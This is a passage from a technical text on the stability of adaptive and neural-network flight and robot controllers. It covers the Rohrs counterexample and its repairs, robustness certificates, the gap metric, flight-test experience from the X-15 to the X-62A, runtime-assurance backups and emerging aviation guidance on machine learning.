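$$\dot{k}_y = -y\,e, \qquad \dot{k}_r = -r\,e$$

The ideal gains are $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$. For the nominal model, the stability proof takes a few lines. The error follows

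$$\dot{e} = -3e + 2(k_y + 1)y + 2(k_r - 1.5)r$$

so the function $V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + (k_y+1)^2 + (k_r-1.5)^2$ changes at the rate $\dot{V} = -3e^2$, because all the other terms cancel. $V$ never rises, the gains stay bounded and the error dies out. The controller never uses the numbers 2 and 1 in the plant's equation, and a similar proof works for any first-order plant if the sign of its gain is known.

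Rohrs and colleagues then simulated this plant instead:

$$\frac{2}{s+1} \cdot \frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}$$

The extra factor acts like two lags of about 0.07 seconds each, roughly fifteen times faster than the plant's own lag. By classical standards it is harmless. With the gains fixed at their ideal values, the loop has a gain margin of 17.0 (24.6 decibels) and a phase margin of about 108°. With the gains free to adapt, the simulations gave these results:

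| Reference | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | None | Stable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Slow drift in the gain, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Slower drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant with the extra lags responds half a cycle late. The adaptation rule changes the gains in the direction that would reduce the error if the plant responded promptly. Because of the delay, the change increases the error instead, which causes the rule to change the gains further.

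The slow drift has a different cause, and the last case in the table is simple enough to work out by hand. With a reference of zero, the error is the measured output itself, so $\dot{k}_y = -y^2$ and the gain can only move in one direction. Writing $K$ for $-k_y$, a constant disturbance $d$ leaves a measured output of about $d/(1+2K)$, which gives

$$\dot{K} = \frac{d^2}{(1+2K)^2}$$

The loop becomes unstable when the gain $K$ reaches 17.0. A disturbance of 3 raises $K$ to that value in about 800 seconds from the starting value of 0.65 used by Rohrs and colleagues. A disturbance of 0.3 takes a hundred times as long, about 22 hours. Until then, the measured output keeps shrinking as the gain rises, so the controller would appear to improve steadily during a one-hour test with the smaller disturbance.

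The proof failed because it assumes that the plant's relative degree is known. Relative degree is how many more powers of $s$ the transfer function has in its denominator than in its numerator, and it is 1 for the nominal model but 3 for the simulated plant. With the correct value, the designer can keep the phase lag from gain error to output error at or below 90°, which the cancellation in $\dot{V}$ requires. The simulated plant's extra lags push the phase lag past 90° at about 4 radians per second. The proof also assumes no disturbances. A disturbance causes the drift, and the lags missing from the model make a large gain unstable.

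Proofs for digital adaptive controllers have similar conditions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists a known delay, known upper limits on the model's order and a known sign for the model's first input coefficient.

Most of the learned controllers in earlier sections have fixed weights after training, so their gains cannot drift in this way, but the gains of a network that keeps learning in operation can.

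### Replies and repairs

In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave a different explanation. A constant reference can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In this example, any pair of gains with $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$ gives zero error once the output has settled. This includes both $k_y = -1$, $k_r = 1.5$ and the unstable pair $k_y = -20$, $k_r = 20.5$. Small disturbances can push the gains along this line without producing an error that would pull them back.

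Åström's remedy was a reference containing a strong enough low-frequency sine wave, which determines both gains. If the operator can't choose the reference, the controller can monitor how informative it is, and add a small test signal or stop adapting when it isn't informative enough. He summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such signals help, but warned that the loop may still tolerate only extremely small model errors.

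Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded in a report that the existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. They had softened this position by their 1985 paper of the same title, which accepts the algorithms where a known stable backup controller can take over. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The two sides also worked together on a report, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

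Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, sort the repairs into two groups. The first keeps the adaptation rule and requires informative reference signals, as Åström proposed. The second changes the rule, most simply by limiting the gain.

In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved that such a limit keeps every signal bounded for a class of missing dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. In their simulation, they fixed $k_r$ at 1.5 and let only $k_y$ adapt, with a limit of −16.7. With the reference that had destabilised the original controller, $k_y$ drifted for 1,377.5 simulated seconds until it reached the limit, and then stayed there. Without the limit, the simulated system became unstable.

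Bounded signals are a weak guarantee. With the gain at its limit of −16.7, the loop is only 2 percent away from instability, and with a constant reference of 10 the gain cycled on and off that limit endlessly. Hussain and colleagues also used the equations of the missing lags to choose the limit. If the lags were 10 percent slower, the loop would go unstable at a gain magnitude of 15.5, before the gain reached its limit. A tighter limit would be much safer. A limit of −3 still allows the ideal gain of −1, and at that limit the loop gain could rise by another factor of 5.7 before the loop became unstable.

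Later proofs include a limit on how large the missing dynamics can be. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that the effect of past states fades exponentially in its adaptive loop, so the small-gain theorem gives a tolerance for unmodelled dynamics, much as it would for a linear loop. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold, and it counts the error of a neural-network model as unmodelled dynamics. A larger network may reduce that error but can also be more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers the threshold, so a more accurate model does not always give a stronger guarantee.

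### From measured model error to a certificate

If the gains are fixed, an engineer can build a certificate that covers the missing lags from measurements alone, without equations for them:

1. Measure the plant's frequency response and divide it by the model's. The distance of this ratio from 1 is the relative error at each frequency.
2. Draw a curve $W(\omega)$ above the measured errors, with some allowance for noise and for differences between machines.
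3. Collect new data and check whether any plant below the curve could have produced them.
4. Prove stability for every plant below the curve.

For the plant in the Rohrs example, the relative errors are:

| Frequency (rad/s) | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

Once the error exceeds 1, the true response could have any phase at all. The loop can still be stable if it hardly responds at those frequencies. By the small-gain theorem, a controller with a fixed gain $K$ stabilises every plant below the curve if, at every frequency,

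$$W(\omega)\left|\frac{2K}{j\omega + 1 + 2K}\right| < 1$$

The theorem assumes that the missing dynamics are stable by themselves. If $W$ matches the errors in the table exactly, the proof works for gains up to 17.0, which is also where the real loop goes unstable. If the engineer sets $W$ 20 percent higher, the provable limit drops to 8.7. That is still far above the ideal gain of 1, so the extra caution does little harm here.

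Control engineers call step 3 model validation, although it can only reject a model. Suppose the curve allows an error of 0.60 at 4 radians per second, and noise can change a measurement by at most 0.05. A measured error of 0.68 on a new vehicle contradicts the curve, because noise can account for at most 0.05 of the 0.08 excess. A measurement of 0.62 does not contradict it. Even a hundred measurements below 0.60 would not prove that the next vehicle also stays below the curve.

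The allowance for noise needs care because an engineer who assumes enough noise can reconcile almost any data with almost any model. A misfit between model and data can come from either external noise or missing dynamics, but only the missing dynamics can make a linear loop unstable. Repeating the same experiment helps to separate the two, since random noise averages out and the effect of a missing lag appears every time. The e-value tests of Trakas and colleagues can be used to continue such checks during operation.

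### The gap metric

Relative error is a poor measure of the difference between the model and the real plant when one is stable and the other is not. For example, $100/(s+1)$ is stable and $100/(s-1)$ is unstable, so after a brief push the first plant's output returns to zero while the second's grows without limit. Their relative error is 2 at low frequencies, which suggests completely different plants. Yet with a feedback gain of 1, the two closed loops settle at rates of 101 and 99 per second and respond almost identically.

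The gap metric measures how different two plants are under feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ν-gap, the version that is easiest to calculate, is the largest value over all frequencies of

$$\frac{|P_1 - P_2|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2|^2}}$$

provided that the two plants also pass a test that compares their numbers of unstable modes and how their responses circle the origin. If they fail it, the gap is 1. The two plants above pass, and their gap is $200/10{,}001$, or 0.02.

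A controller stabilises every plant whose gap from the nominal model is smaller than a tolerance, which depends on the controller and the model. For the nominal plant in the Rohrs example, the tolerance is 0.71 for a fixed gain $K$ of 1 and $1/\sqrt{1+K^2}$ for larger gains. The gap between the nominal plant and the one with the extra lags is 0.21, which guarantees stability for gains up to 4.7, compared with 17.0 for the frequency-by-frequency curve. The gap is more conservative because it applies the worst mismatch, at about 6 radians per second, to every frequency. It also depends on the units of the input and output, so engineers have to scale both sensibly first.

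### What finite data cannot establish

The measurements in these examples can come from ordinary tests, so tests can contribute to a guarantee. But the curve has to cover every frequency, and tests can measure only some of them.

Data recorded while a controller is running can leave the plant undetermined even at the frequencies that were tested. Suppose a plant follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$ and the controller is $u_t = -x_t$. Every recorded state follows $x_{t+1} = (a-b)x_t$, so the data determine only $a - b$. If this is 0.5, the plant could have $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, or $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.0$. Tripling the controller's gain would multiply the first plant's state by −0.3 at each step, which is stable, and the second's by −1.5, which is unstable. More generally, Anderson points out that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. A network retrained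 on data from its predecessor can fall outside that range.

Adding a test signal to the command can resolve this ambiguity. In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) work out how varied the signal must be for a common class of linear models, and design signals that keep the resulting movement within set limits. For the plant above, a command that switches irregularly between two small values is enough. Their result assumes that the plant belongs to the chosen class, which the same data can't prove.

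The assumption is necessary because many plants can match a finite record exactly. Suppose an engineer tests the loop $\dot{x} = -x$ from every starting state between −1 and 1 with perfect sensors. The loop

$$\dot{x} = -x + \max(0,\, x-1)^3$$

would give exactly the same results, but it diverges from any state above 2.32. A similar example exists for any limit on the test. A resonance can lie above the highest frequency, a fault can begin after the last trial, and a valve can stick at a temperature that nobody tried. More data narrow the possibilities only within the range they cover. Every guarantee about the real machine therefore rests on an assumption about what lies outside that range.

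### Physical assumptions that can fill the gaps

Some of these assumptions are easy to defend. For example, a motor with torque limit $\tau$ driving a rigid load of inertia $J$ cannot produce sinusoidal motion with an amplitude above $\tau/(J\omega^2)$ at frequency $\omega$, because a larger motion would need more torque than the motor can supply. This maximum amplitude falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in frequency.

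At high frequencies, the engineer needs only a rough limit on the model's relative error. With a fixed gain of 1, the condition for the nominal plant in the Rohrs example allows a relative error of 50 at 100 radians per second. A resonance there amplifies the response by about $1/(2\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, so the amplification reaches 50 only if the damping ratio is below about 0.01. Bare metal parts can have less damping than that, so the engineer should check the structure's damping.

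Damping also limits how much a plant's frequency response can change between two measured frequencies. If the plant's response to a brief pulse never exceeds $Me^{-\sigma t}$, its frequency response changes by at most $M/\sigma^2$ per radian per second. The nominal plant has $M = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, so with measurements every 0.1 radians per second, the frequency response at any point in between is within 0.1 of the nearest measurement. A lightly damped plant has a small $\sigma$ and needs much more closely spaced measurements.

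Conservation of energy gives the most general limit. A structure without its own power source cannot release more energy than it has received. If a motor pushes on such a structure where a sensor measures velocity, the velocity never lags or leads the force by more than 90°, however many ways the structure can bend, so an ideal damper at that point can't destabilise it. This 90° bound is much like the phase condition in the proof that Rohrs and colleagues examined, but it holds only for the structure. Actuator lag and computer delay add phase, and moving the sensor away from the motor removes the guarantee, as with the cart whose controller measured the tip of a flexible rod.

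Physical laws don't constrain software's behavior the way they constrain a machine's motion. A computer that normally takes 5 milliseconds may take 50 when another program starts, and a network may respond very differently after an update. Engineers can sometimes enforce a limit instead of assuming it holds. A watchdog timer can switch to a backup controller when a command is late, and a filter can reduce the loop gain at untested frequencies. A monitor can also stop the machine when it leaves the tested range of speeds, provided that stopping is safe.

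### Predicting instability from a learned model

Kumar and Barth (2026), in *Control-Oriented Learning for Dynamic Tracking and Stability Analysis of Soft Pneumatic Actuators*, tested whether a model learned from data could predict when a real soft actuator would go unstable. The actuator consists of three parallel 3D-printed bellows, 196 millimetres long, that stretch and bend under air pressure. Such actuators are hard to model from physics because they deform continuously and their material ages.

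They recorded 500 seconds of motion while the pressures changed in steps. One part of the model is a polynomial that gives the resting position for each set of pressures. The other is a linear equation for how the tip moves towards that position, based on its three most recent deviations. The controller was conventional, with one set of gains on the position error and another on its accumulated total. Combining the controller with the linear equation gives a matrix that advances the whole loop by one time step. If the matrix's spectral radius, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, is below 1, the model predicts that the loop is stable.

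Kumar and Barth then chose gains at random, calculated the prediction and ran each controller on the hardware, with the tip following a circle once every 10 seconds:

| Typical position gain | Typical accumulated-error gain | Predicted spectral radius | Behaviour on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Below 1 | Stable tracking |
| 5 | 5 | Close to 1 | Oscillation |
| 10 | 1 | Above 1 | Rapid divergence, stopped early to prevent damage |

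All three predictions were right, but Kumar and Barth call these runs representative and do not report how many gain settings they tried or whether any prediction was wrong. Even if the three settings had been chosen at random, three correct predictions would rule out only error rates above 63 percent, by the zero-failure bound. The settings are also far apart, so a fairly inaccurate model might have classified them correctly. A stricter test would increase the position gain in small steps between 5 and 10 and compare the predicted and actual borders.

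The experiment still has an advantage over most studies in this field, because the hardware test could have shown the prediction to be wrong. It does not provide a certificate, since the calculation covers only one learned model, not an uncertainty set around it. Kumar and Barth say that the analysis is local and may not hold after large changes in operating point or long-term drift in the material. They also collected all their data in free space, so pressing against an object would add dynamics missing from the training data.

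### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is meant to make a controller robust before it runs on hardware. During training, the simulator picks new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay in each episode, so the network has to work across many plants. Troudet's 1993 neural controller, trained on varied aircraft models, was an early example.

The choice of what to randomise matters more than the number of plants. Suppose an engineer trains a controller $u = -Ky$ on thousands of plants of the form $g/(s+a)$, with positive $g$ and $a$ drawn at random. The loop is stable for all of these plants at any positive gain, and a higher gain always reduces the effect of disturbances, so training that rewards small errors will keep raising $K$. If the real plant has the extra lags of the Rohrs example, the loop fails once $K \times g$ reaches about 34, however many combinations of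 $g$ and $a$ the training covered. Adding a random lag to the simulator would discourage high gains, but the engineer would have to anticipate the need for it.

Training also usually maximises the average reward, so a controller that fails on 1 percent of the simulated plants loses little of it. A certificate for ten independent parameters would have to cover plants where all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges, but training on the same ranges will almost certainly never include one, because the chance of drawing it is one in 10 billion.

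After training, the engineer can test the controller on newly drawn simulated plants and, if it never fails, use the zero-failure bound to put an upper limit on its failure rate across the simulated distribution. The result applies to the real machine only if that machine resembles the simulated ones, whose distribution the engineer chose, often by guesswork.

### Bounding the difference with paired trials

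Paired trials measure how closely the simulation matches the hardware. The engineer runs the same controller in both, from the same starting state and with the same commands, and records the largest distance between the two trajectories. If 59 randomly chosen pairs never differ by more than 8 centimetres, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of future pairs will differ by more than that. If the simulated robot always stays at least 12 centimetres from the walls, the real one should then stay at least 4 centimetres away in at least 95 percent of runs.

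This approach needs no equations for the missing dynamics, because the measured difference already includes their effect. It works for neural networks and can make thousands of simulations that take little compute relevant to the hardware. It has the usual limits of a statistical bound, and a 5 percent failure rate is far too high for most vehicles.

The difference between the model's output and the plant's also depends on the controller. In the Rohrs example, suppose the reference is a sine wave of amplitude 1 at 16.1 radians per second, and the controller has fixed gains that give zero error for a constant reference. With $K = 1$, the outputs of the nominal model and of the plant with the extra lags differ by 0.22. With $K = 16$, they differ by about 17, because the loop with the extra lags is close to instability and the nominal loop is not. A bound measured with $K = 1$ would therefore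 be too small for $K = 16$ by a factor of about 76.

An engineer who uses the bound to justify a more aggressive controller therefore has to collect new pairs with that controller. The same applies after retraining, a software update or a change of payload. The hardware runs are most likely to break the machine close to the stability limit, where the difference grows fastest. Raising the gain in small steps, with new pairs at each step, gives some warning because the difference usually starts to grow before the loop fails.

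## Flight experience with adaptive and learned controllers, and what regulators require

Engineers have checked stability margins on real aircraft for decades. The usual targets, a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45°, come from a US Air Force specification.

### The origin of 6 decibels and 45°

The Air Force issued MIL-F-9490D, its general specification for flight control systems, on 6 June 1975. The required margins depend on the frequency of the motion and the speed of the aircraft:

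| Frequency of the motion | Normal operating speeds | At the limit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 cycles per second | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° |
| From 0.06 up to the first structural bending mode | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° |
| Above the first bending mode | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° |

The 6-decibel gain margin and 45° phase margin apply to the ordinary motions of a nearly rigid aircraft at normal speeds. Structural bending requires larger margins, presumably because engineers model it less accurately. The plus-or-minus signs mean the loop must stay stable when its gain halves as well as when it doubles. Shin and colleagues raised the gain of their missile autopilot but did not lower it, so their test would cover half of this gain requirement.

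Under the specification, engineers vary one feedback path at a time and keep the others at their normal values. The spinning satellite would pass such a test. The F/A-18's original controller also had classical margins well above these figures but did not prevent the falling leaf.

The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced the 1975 text but is inactive for new designs. It refers designers to AS94900, a standard from the engineering society SAE.

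US civil rules for transport aircraft, in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, describe the required behaviour without setting a minimum gain margin in decibels or phase margin in degrees. Section 25.181 requires heavy damping of short-period oscillations, the quick nose-up, nose-down motions. Section 25.672, which covers stability augmentation and other automatic systems, requires that a pilot of ordinary skill can counteract a failure by switching the system off or overriding it. A manufacturer can use gain and phase margins as part of its evidence, but the pilot must be able to counteract a failure even if the margins are good.

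### Measuring a margin in flight

Test teams avoid raising the gain to the point of instability with a pilot on board. Instead, they use the frequency sweep described earlier, adding the test signal to an actuator command. They start at a mild flight condition and move towards harder ones in small steps, comparing the measured margin with the simulation's prediction before each new step.

Suppose an aircraft has fixed controller gains and a measured gain margin of 10 decibels at 200 knots. A control surface's effect grows with dynamic pressure, which is proportional to air density and the square of speed. Speeding up to 220 knots at the same altitude should therefore raise the loop gain by 1.7 decibels and reduce the margin to 8.3 decibels. At 240 knots, the predicted margin is 6.8 decibels, which still meets the requirement.

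If the sweep at 220 knots shows a margin of only 7.3 decibels, the margin has fallen about 1.6 times as fast as predicted. At that rate, it would be about 4.8 decibels at 240 knots. The team should stop and find out why, even though 7.3 decibels is acceptable by itself.

A frequency sweep lasts many seconds, and its result is valid only if the control loop stays the same throughout. If the controller keeps learning during the sweep, the result mixes the margins of several controllers. Engineers can freeze the network's weights during the sweep, but the measured margin then applies only to those weights and may change when learning resumes.

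### The loss of X-15 number 3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. The third one had the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gains. Throughout the flight, the MH-96 in effect repeated the gain-to-failure test, raising a gain until the loop showed the small oscillation that marks the border of instability, then lowering it before the loop failed.

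The X-15 used this design because its flight conditions varied widely. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that the aircraft flew at dynamic pressures from almost zero to about 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain high enough for the thinnest air would be far too high at lower altitudes. The engineers had also encountered hysteresis, structural resonance and limits on actuator speed during development before the system flew.

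On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams reached Mach 5.2 and a peak altitude of 266,000 feet. In NASA's account, an electrical disturbance during the climb had made the aircraft harder to control, and its heading slowly drifted. The accident record gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small thrusters and continues a precision tracking task |
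| 10:33:25 | The ground controller tells him he is a little high but in good shape |
| 10:33:39 | Adams reports that the controls seem "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three revolutions, the aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive at 45° |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to oscillate and drives the control surfaces to their limits at 26° per second, their highest speed |

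The pitching grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart, and Adams died.

The spin began 36 seconds before the MH-96 adaptive system started to oscillate, so the oscillation did not start the loss of control. However, the aircraft had come out of the spin when the oscillation began, so the oscillation mattered to the outcome.

The dive strained the control loop because air density increased so quickly. At the descent rate of about 160,000 feet per minute, density rises roughly tenfold every 20 seconds. With a fixed controller gain and little change in speed, the loop gain rises by the same factor, or 20 decibels.

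The speed limit on the surfaces makes this worse. For example, a surface commanded to swing 10° either way once a second needs a peak speed of 63° per second. If it is limited to 26° per second, it swings only 6.5° either way and lags the command by about 49° of phase. That lag alone would use up a phase margin of 45°, and a small-signal sweep would never show it.

People have disagreed about how much the controller contributed to the accident. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board's recommendations included a heading display in the control room and medical screening for vertigo. Decades later, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* re-examined the accident to resolve remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. It describes the accident as the only fatal one in aerospace flight involving a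 vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the behaviour with a nonlinear aircraft model and a detailed model of the MH-96, then proposed an adaptive controller with a stability proof. Their simulation shows that the known mechanism could have caused the oscillation. It is harder to tell whether Adams would have survived with fixed gains or with the proposed controller, because that depends on how well the models describe an aircraft that had just left a hypersonic spin.

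Judging all adaptive control by the MH-96 would also be unfair. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes the adaptive systems flown up to then as experimental or prototype, and nobody had seriously tried to optimise their performance.

### Neural networks on the F-15

NASA later used a modified F-15 with canards (extra control surfaces near its nose) to test neural networks that learned in flight. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes the earlier approach. A network estimated how strongly the aircraft responded to its motion and its control surfaces, and a controller used those estimates.

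In the later version, the network corrected the commands directly. Bosworth's slides show that its pitch part combined seven inputs, including the angle of attack, the tracking errors and the commands for all three axes. Each input had one adjustable weight. The weights followed a rule of the form

$$\dot W = -G\left(U_{err}B + L\,|U_{err}|\,W\right)$$

where $B$ is the input, $U_{err}$ is the correction that the ordinary feedback still has to make, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $L$ pulls the weight back towards zero. If the input and the sign of the error stay constant, the weight settles at a size of $|B|/L$ and doesn't grow forever.

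The engineers added dead zones, which made the rule ignore small errors, and set fixed limits on the weights. Dead zones directly counter slow drift. In the Rohrs example with a constant disturbance of 0.3, ignoring outputs below 0.1 would stop the drift at a gain of 1, far below the gain of 17 where the loop fails.

The project also had safeguards outside the network. According to NASA's fact sheet, the team tested the software on a ground bench before flying it with simulated failures in a limited part of the flight envelope. The pilot could switch off the research controller and return to the aircraft's conventional controls.

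The engineers simulated damage by changing a multiplier on the signal from angle of attack to the canards, which made the aircraft appear less stable to its controller. A similar change to the earlier plant $\dot x = ax + u$ with $u = -2x$ shrinks its gain margin. With $a = 1$, the gain can drop by 6 decibels before the loop becomes unstable. If damage raises $a$ to 1.5, it can drop by only 2.5 decibels.

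In flight, adaptation improved the stability margins after the destabilising change and made the aircraft follow its reference model more closely. But the weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so a margin measured at one moment might not hold a minute later.

In a second simulated failure, a stabilator frozen in place, pitch control generally improved with the network on, but the pilot's corrections in roll tended to reinforce an oscillation. Because that tendency depended on the pilot as well as the controller, an analysis without a pilot in the loop would have missed it.

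### Simpler adaptation on the F/A-18

The next programme used an F/A-18 with a conventional baseline controller. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* reports that the controller's flight results agreed well with simulation, but that the aircraft's handling had some notable deficiencies. This gave NASA a reasonable reference for judging what adaptation added.

Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues then added three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity. The simplest changed one number in pitch and one in roll. The more complex controllers generally gave better performance and handling but were harder to verify. As on the F-15, the pilot could switch back to the production control system if the research controller caused problems.

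The speed of adaptation was a concern well before these controllers flew. Burken, Nguyen and Griffin warn that a large adaptive gain can cause high-frequency oscillation and reduce robustness, and they propose a modified rule to prevent this. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues compared seven adaptive methods on a simulated transport aircraft, in tests that included added time delay.

Delay is the right thing to test. For example, a plant $\dot x = u$ with the command $u = -x - \theta$, where the controller learns the correction $\theta$ by the rule $\dot\theta = \Gamma x$, has the loop transfer function $(s+\Gamma)/s^2$. The delay margin is 0.71 seconds at a learning rate $\Gamma$ of 1, 0.097 seconds at 10, and 0.010 seconds at 100. The upper gain margin is infinite in all three cases, so a test that only raised the gain would not detect the shrinking delay margin.

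NASA also used the F/A-18 to test an adaptive gain for its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. According to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*, the control law adjusts a multiplier on the attitude controller's total gain when it detects model errors or other undesirable behaviour. Like the MH-96, the law adjusts one overall gain, but it supplements a baseline controller designed to work on its own.

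Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues describe the most demanding of these tests in *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*. The team deliberately destabilised one of the aircraft's bending modes, and the adaptive law suppressed it. Because the bending was real, the test is better evidence than one with a simulated mode, although the engineers knew which mode they would excite.

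### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, different machine-learning agents from four developers flew it with a safety pilot aboard (DARPA, 2023). The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major issues but saw some differences from the simulations (DefenseScoop).

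The agents then flew simulated dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, and the distance between them would have shrunk by 176 feet during a delay of a tenth of a second.

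The agents had more protection than the F-15's network. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits, and engineers left its core unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. The safety pilots could also disengage the agent independently. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that they never had to during the dogfights.

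DefenseScoop reported that in a more recent experiment, the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor. Simulated sensor data can leave out noise, dropouts and delay, so live data made this a more realistic test of the whole control loop.

These accounts report manoeuvres, numbers of flights and interventions, but no gain, phase or delay margin for an agent. Even a sweep at the control surfaces would mostly measure VISTA's conventional control system, which sits between the agent and the surfaces. To measure the agent's contribution, the team would have to add delay or change the gain between the agent and that system, then see when pursuit or collision avoidance broke down.

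### What an independent backup has to guarantee

Arrangements like the X-62A's are called runtime assurance. A monitor watches the aircraft, and a simpler controller or a pilot takes over before the state becomes unrecoverable. The guarantee then depends on the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the network.

The earlier plant $\dot x = x + u$, whose actuator limit of ±1 allows recovery only from states between −1 and 1, shows how to set the switching point. Suppose the learned controller suddenly commands +1 and the switch takes 0.1 seconds. The state must still be below 1 when the backup takes over, so the monitor has to trip at

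$$x = 2e^{-0.1} - 1 = 0.81$$

If switching takes half a second, the trip point drops to 0.21, and the learned controller loses most of its working range.

This calculation depends on the accuracy of the plant model. If the real plant is a quarter more unstable, the recoverable range shrinks to ±0.8 and the trip point for a 0.1-second switch is 0.61, so a monitor set at 0.81 would act too late. Runtime assurance removes the need to model the network, but unmodelled dynamics in the aircraft remain a problem.

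The backup also has to be very reliable. Suppose tests support a failure rate of once in 1,000 hours for the network and once in 10,000 demands for the backup. If the two fail independently, both fail about once in 10 million hours, which is still a hundred times the civil limit of once in a billion hours. A shared sensor or computer would make independence harder to defend.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats a related form of protection as a way to certify neural networks. The approach is attractive because engineers can use conventional methods to analyse a backup controller with a few fixed gains. This protection reduces performance because the monitor has to interrupt some manoeuvres that the network would have completed safely.

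### Guidance on machine learning as of October 2026

No US or European text yet gives a complete, settled route to approval for a learned flight controller. The main documents are at different stages:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| European Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, March 2024 |
| European proposal NPA 2025-07 | Draft specifications, published 10 November 2025; comments closed |
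| European Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| Industry standard ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| US roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan, published July 2024 |

In Europe, the first proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would create general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has applied its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules don't fit.

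Most of the learned controllers in earlier sections come from reinforcement learning, which EASA has only recently addressed. EASA's rulemaking task builds on Issue 02 of its guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The agency added reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, which is still a draft, along with advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A network that moves control surfaces with no real-time human role would belong in that category of automation.

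EASA (2026) lists verification and validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring as evidence, with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. A good test record alone would not satisfy this list. Developers must also show that human override and recovery would work, and the agency cautions that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations.

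Issue 02 also requires evidence across the whole operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing this domain into small boxes and checking the amount of data and the model's stability in each.

The number of boxes grows quickly with each added variable. Ten divisions each of height, speed and angle of attack give 1,000 boxes, and adding payload, gain and delay gives a million. Running one ten-second simulation per box would take 116 days on one computer running in real time. Running 299 trials per box, enough for the 1 percent claim worked out earlier, would take about 95 years. Parallel computing makes this feasible in simulation, but nobody could fly that many tests.

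EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for machine learning in a joint project that reported in 2023. Neither EASA's list of evidence nor its coverage requirement makes a formal proof compulsory. A certificate like those in earlier sections could support a robustness claim, but the applicant would still have to show that the aircraft belongs to the certified uncertainty set. An independent backup can reduce the risk that the network adds, and engineers must assess the backup as part of the whole system.

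US guidance is less detailed. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It favours introducing AI in small steps, starting where the risk is lower, but does not give applicants an approved method of showing compliance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that US and European regulators are still developing guidance that adapts existing standards.

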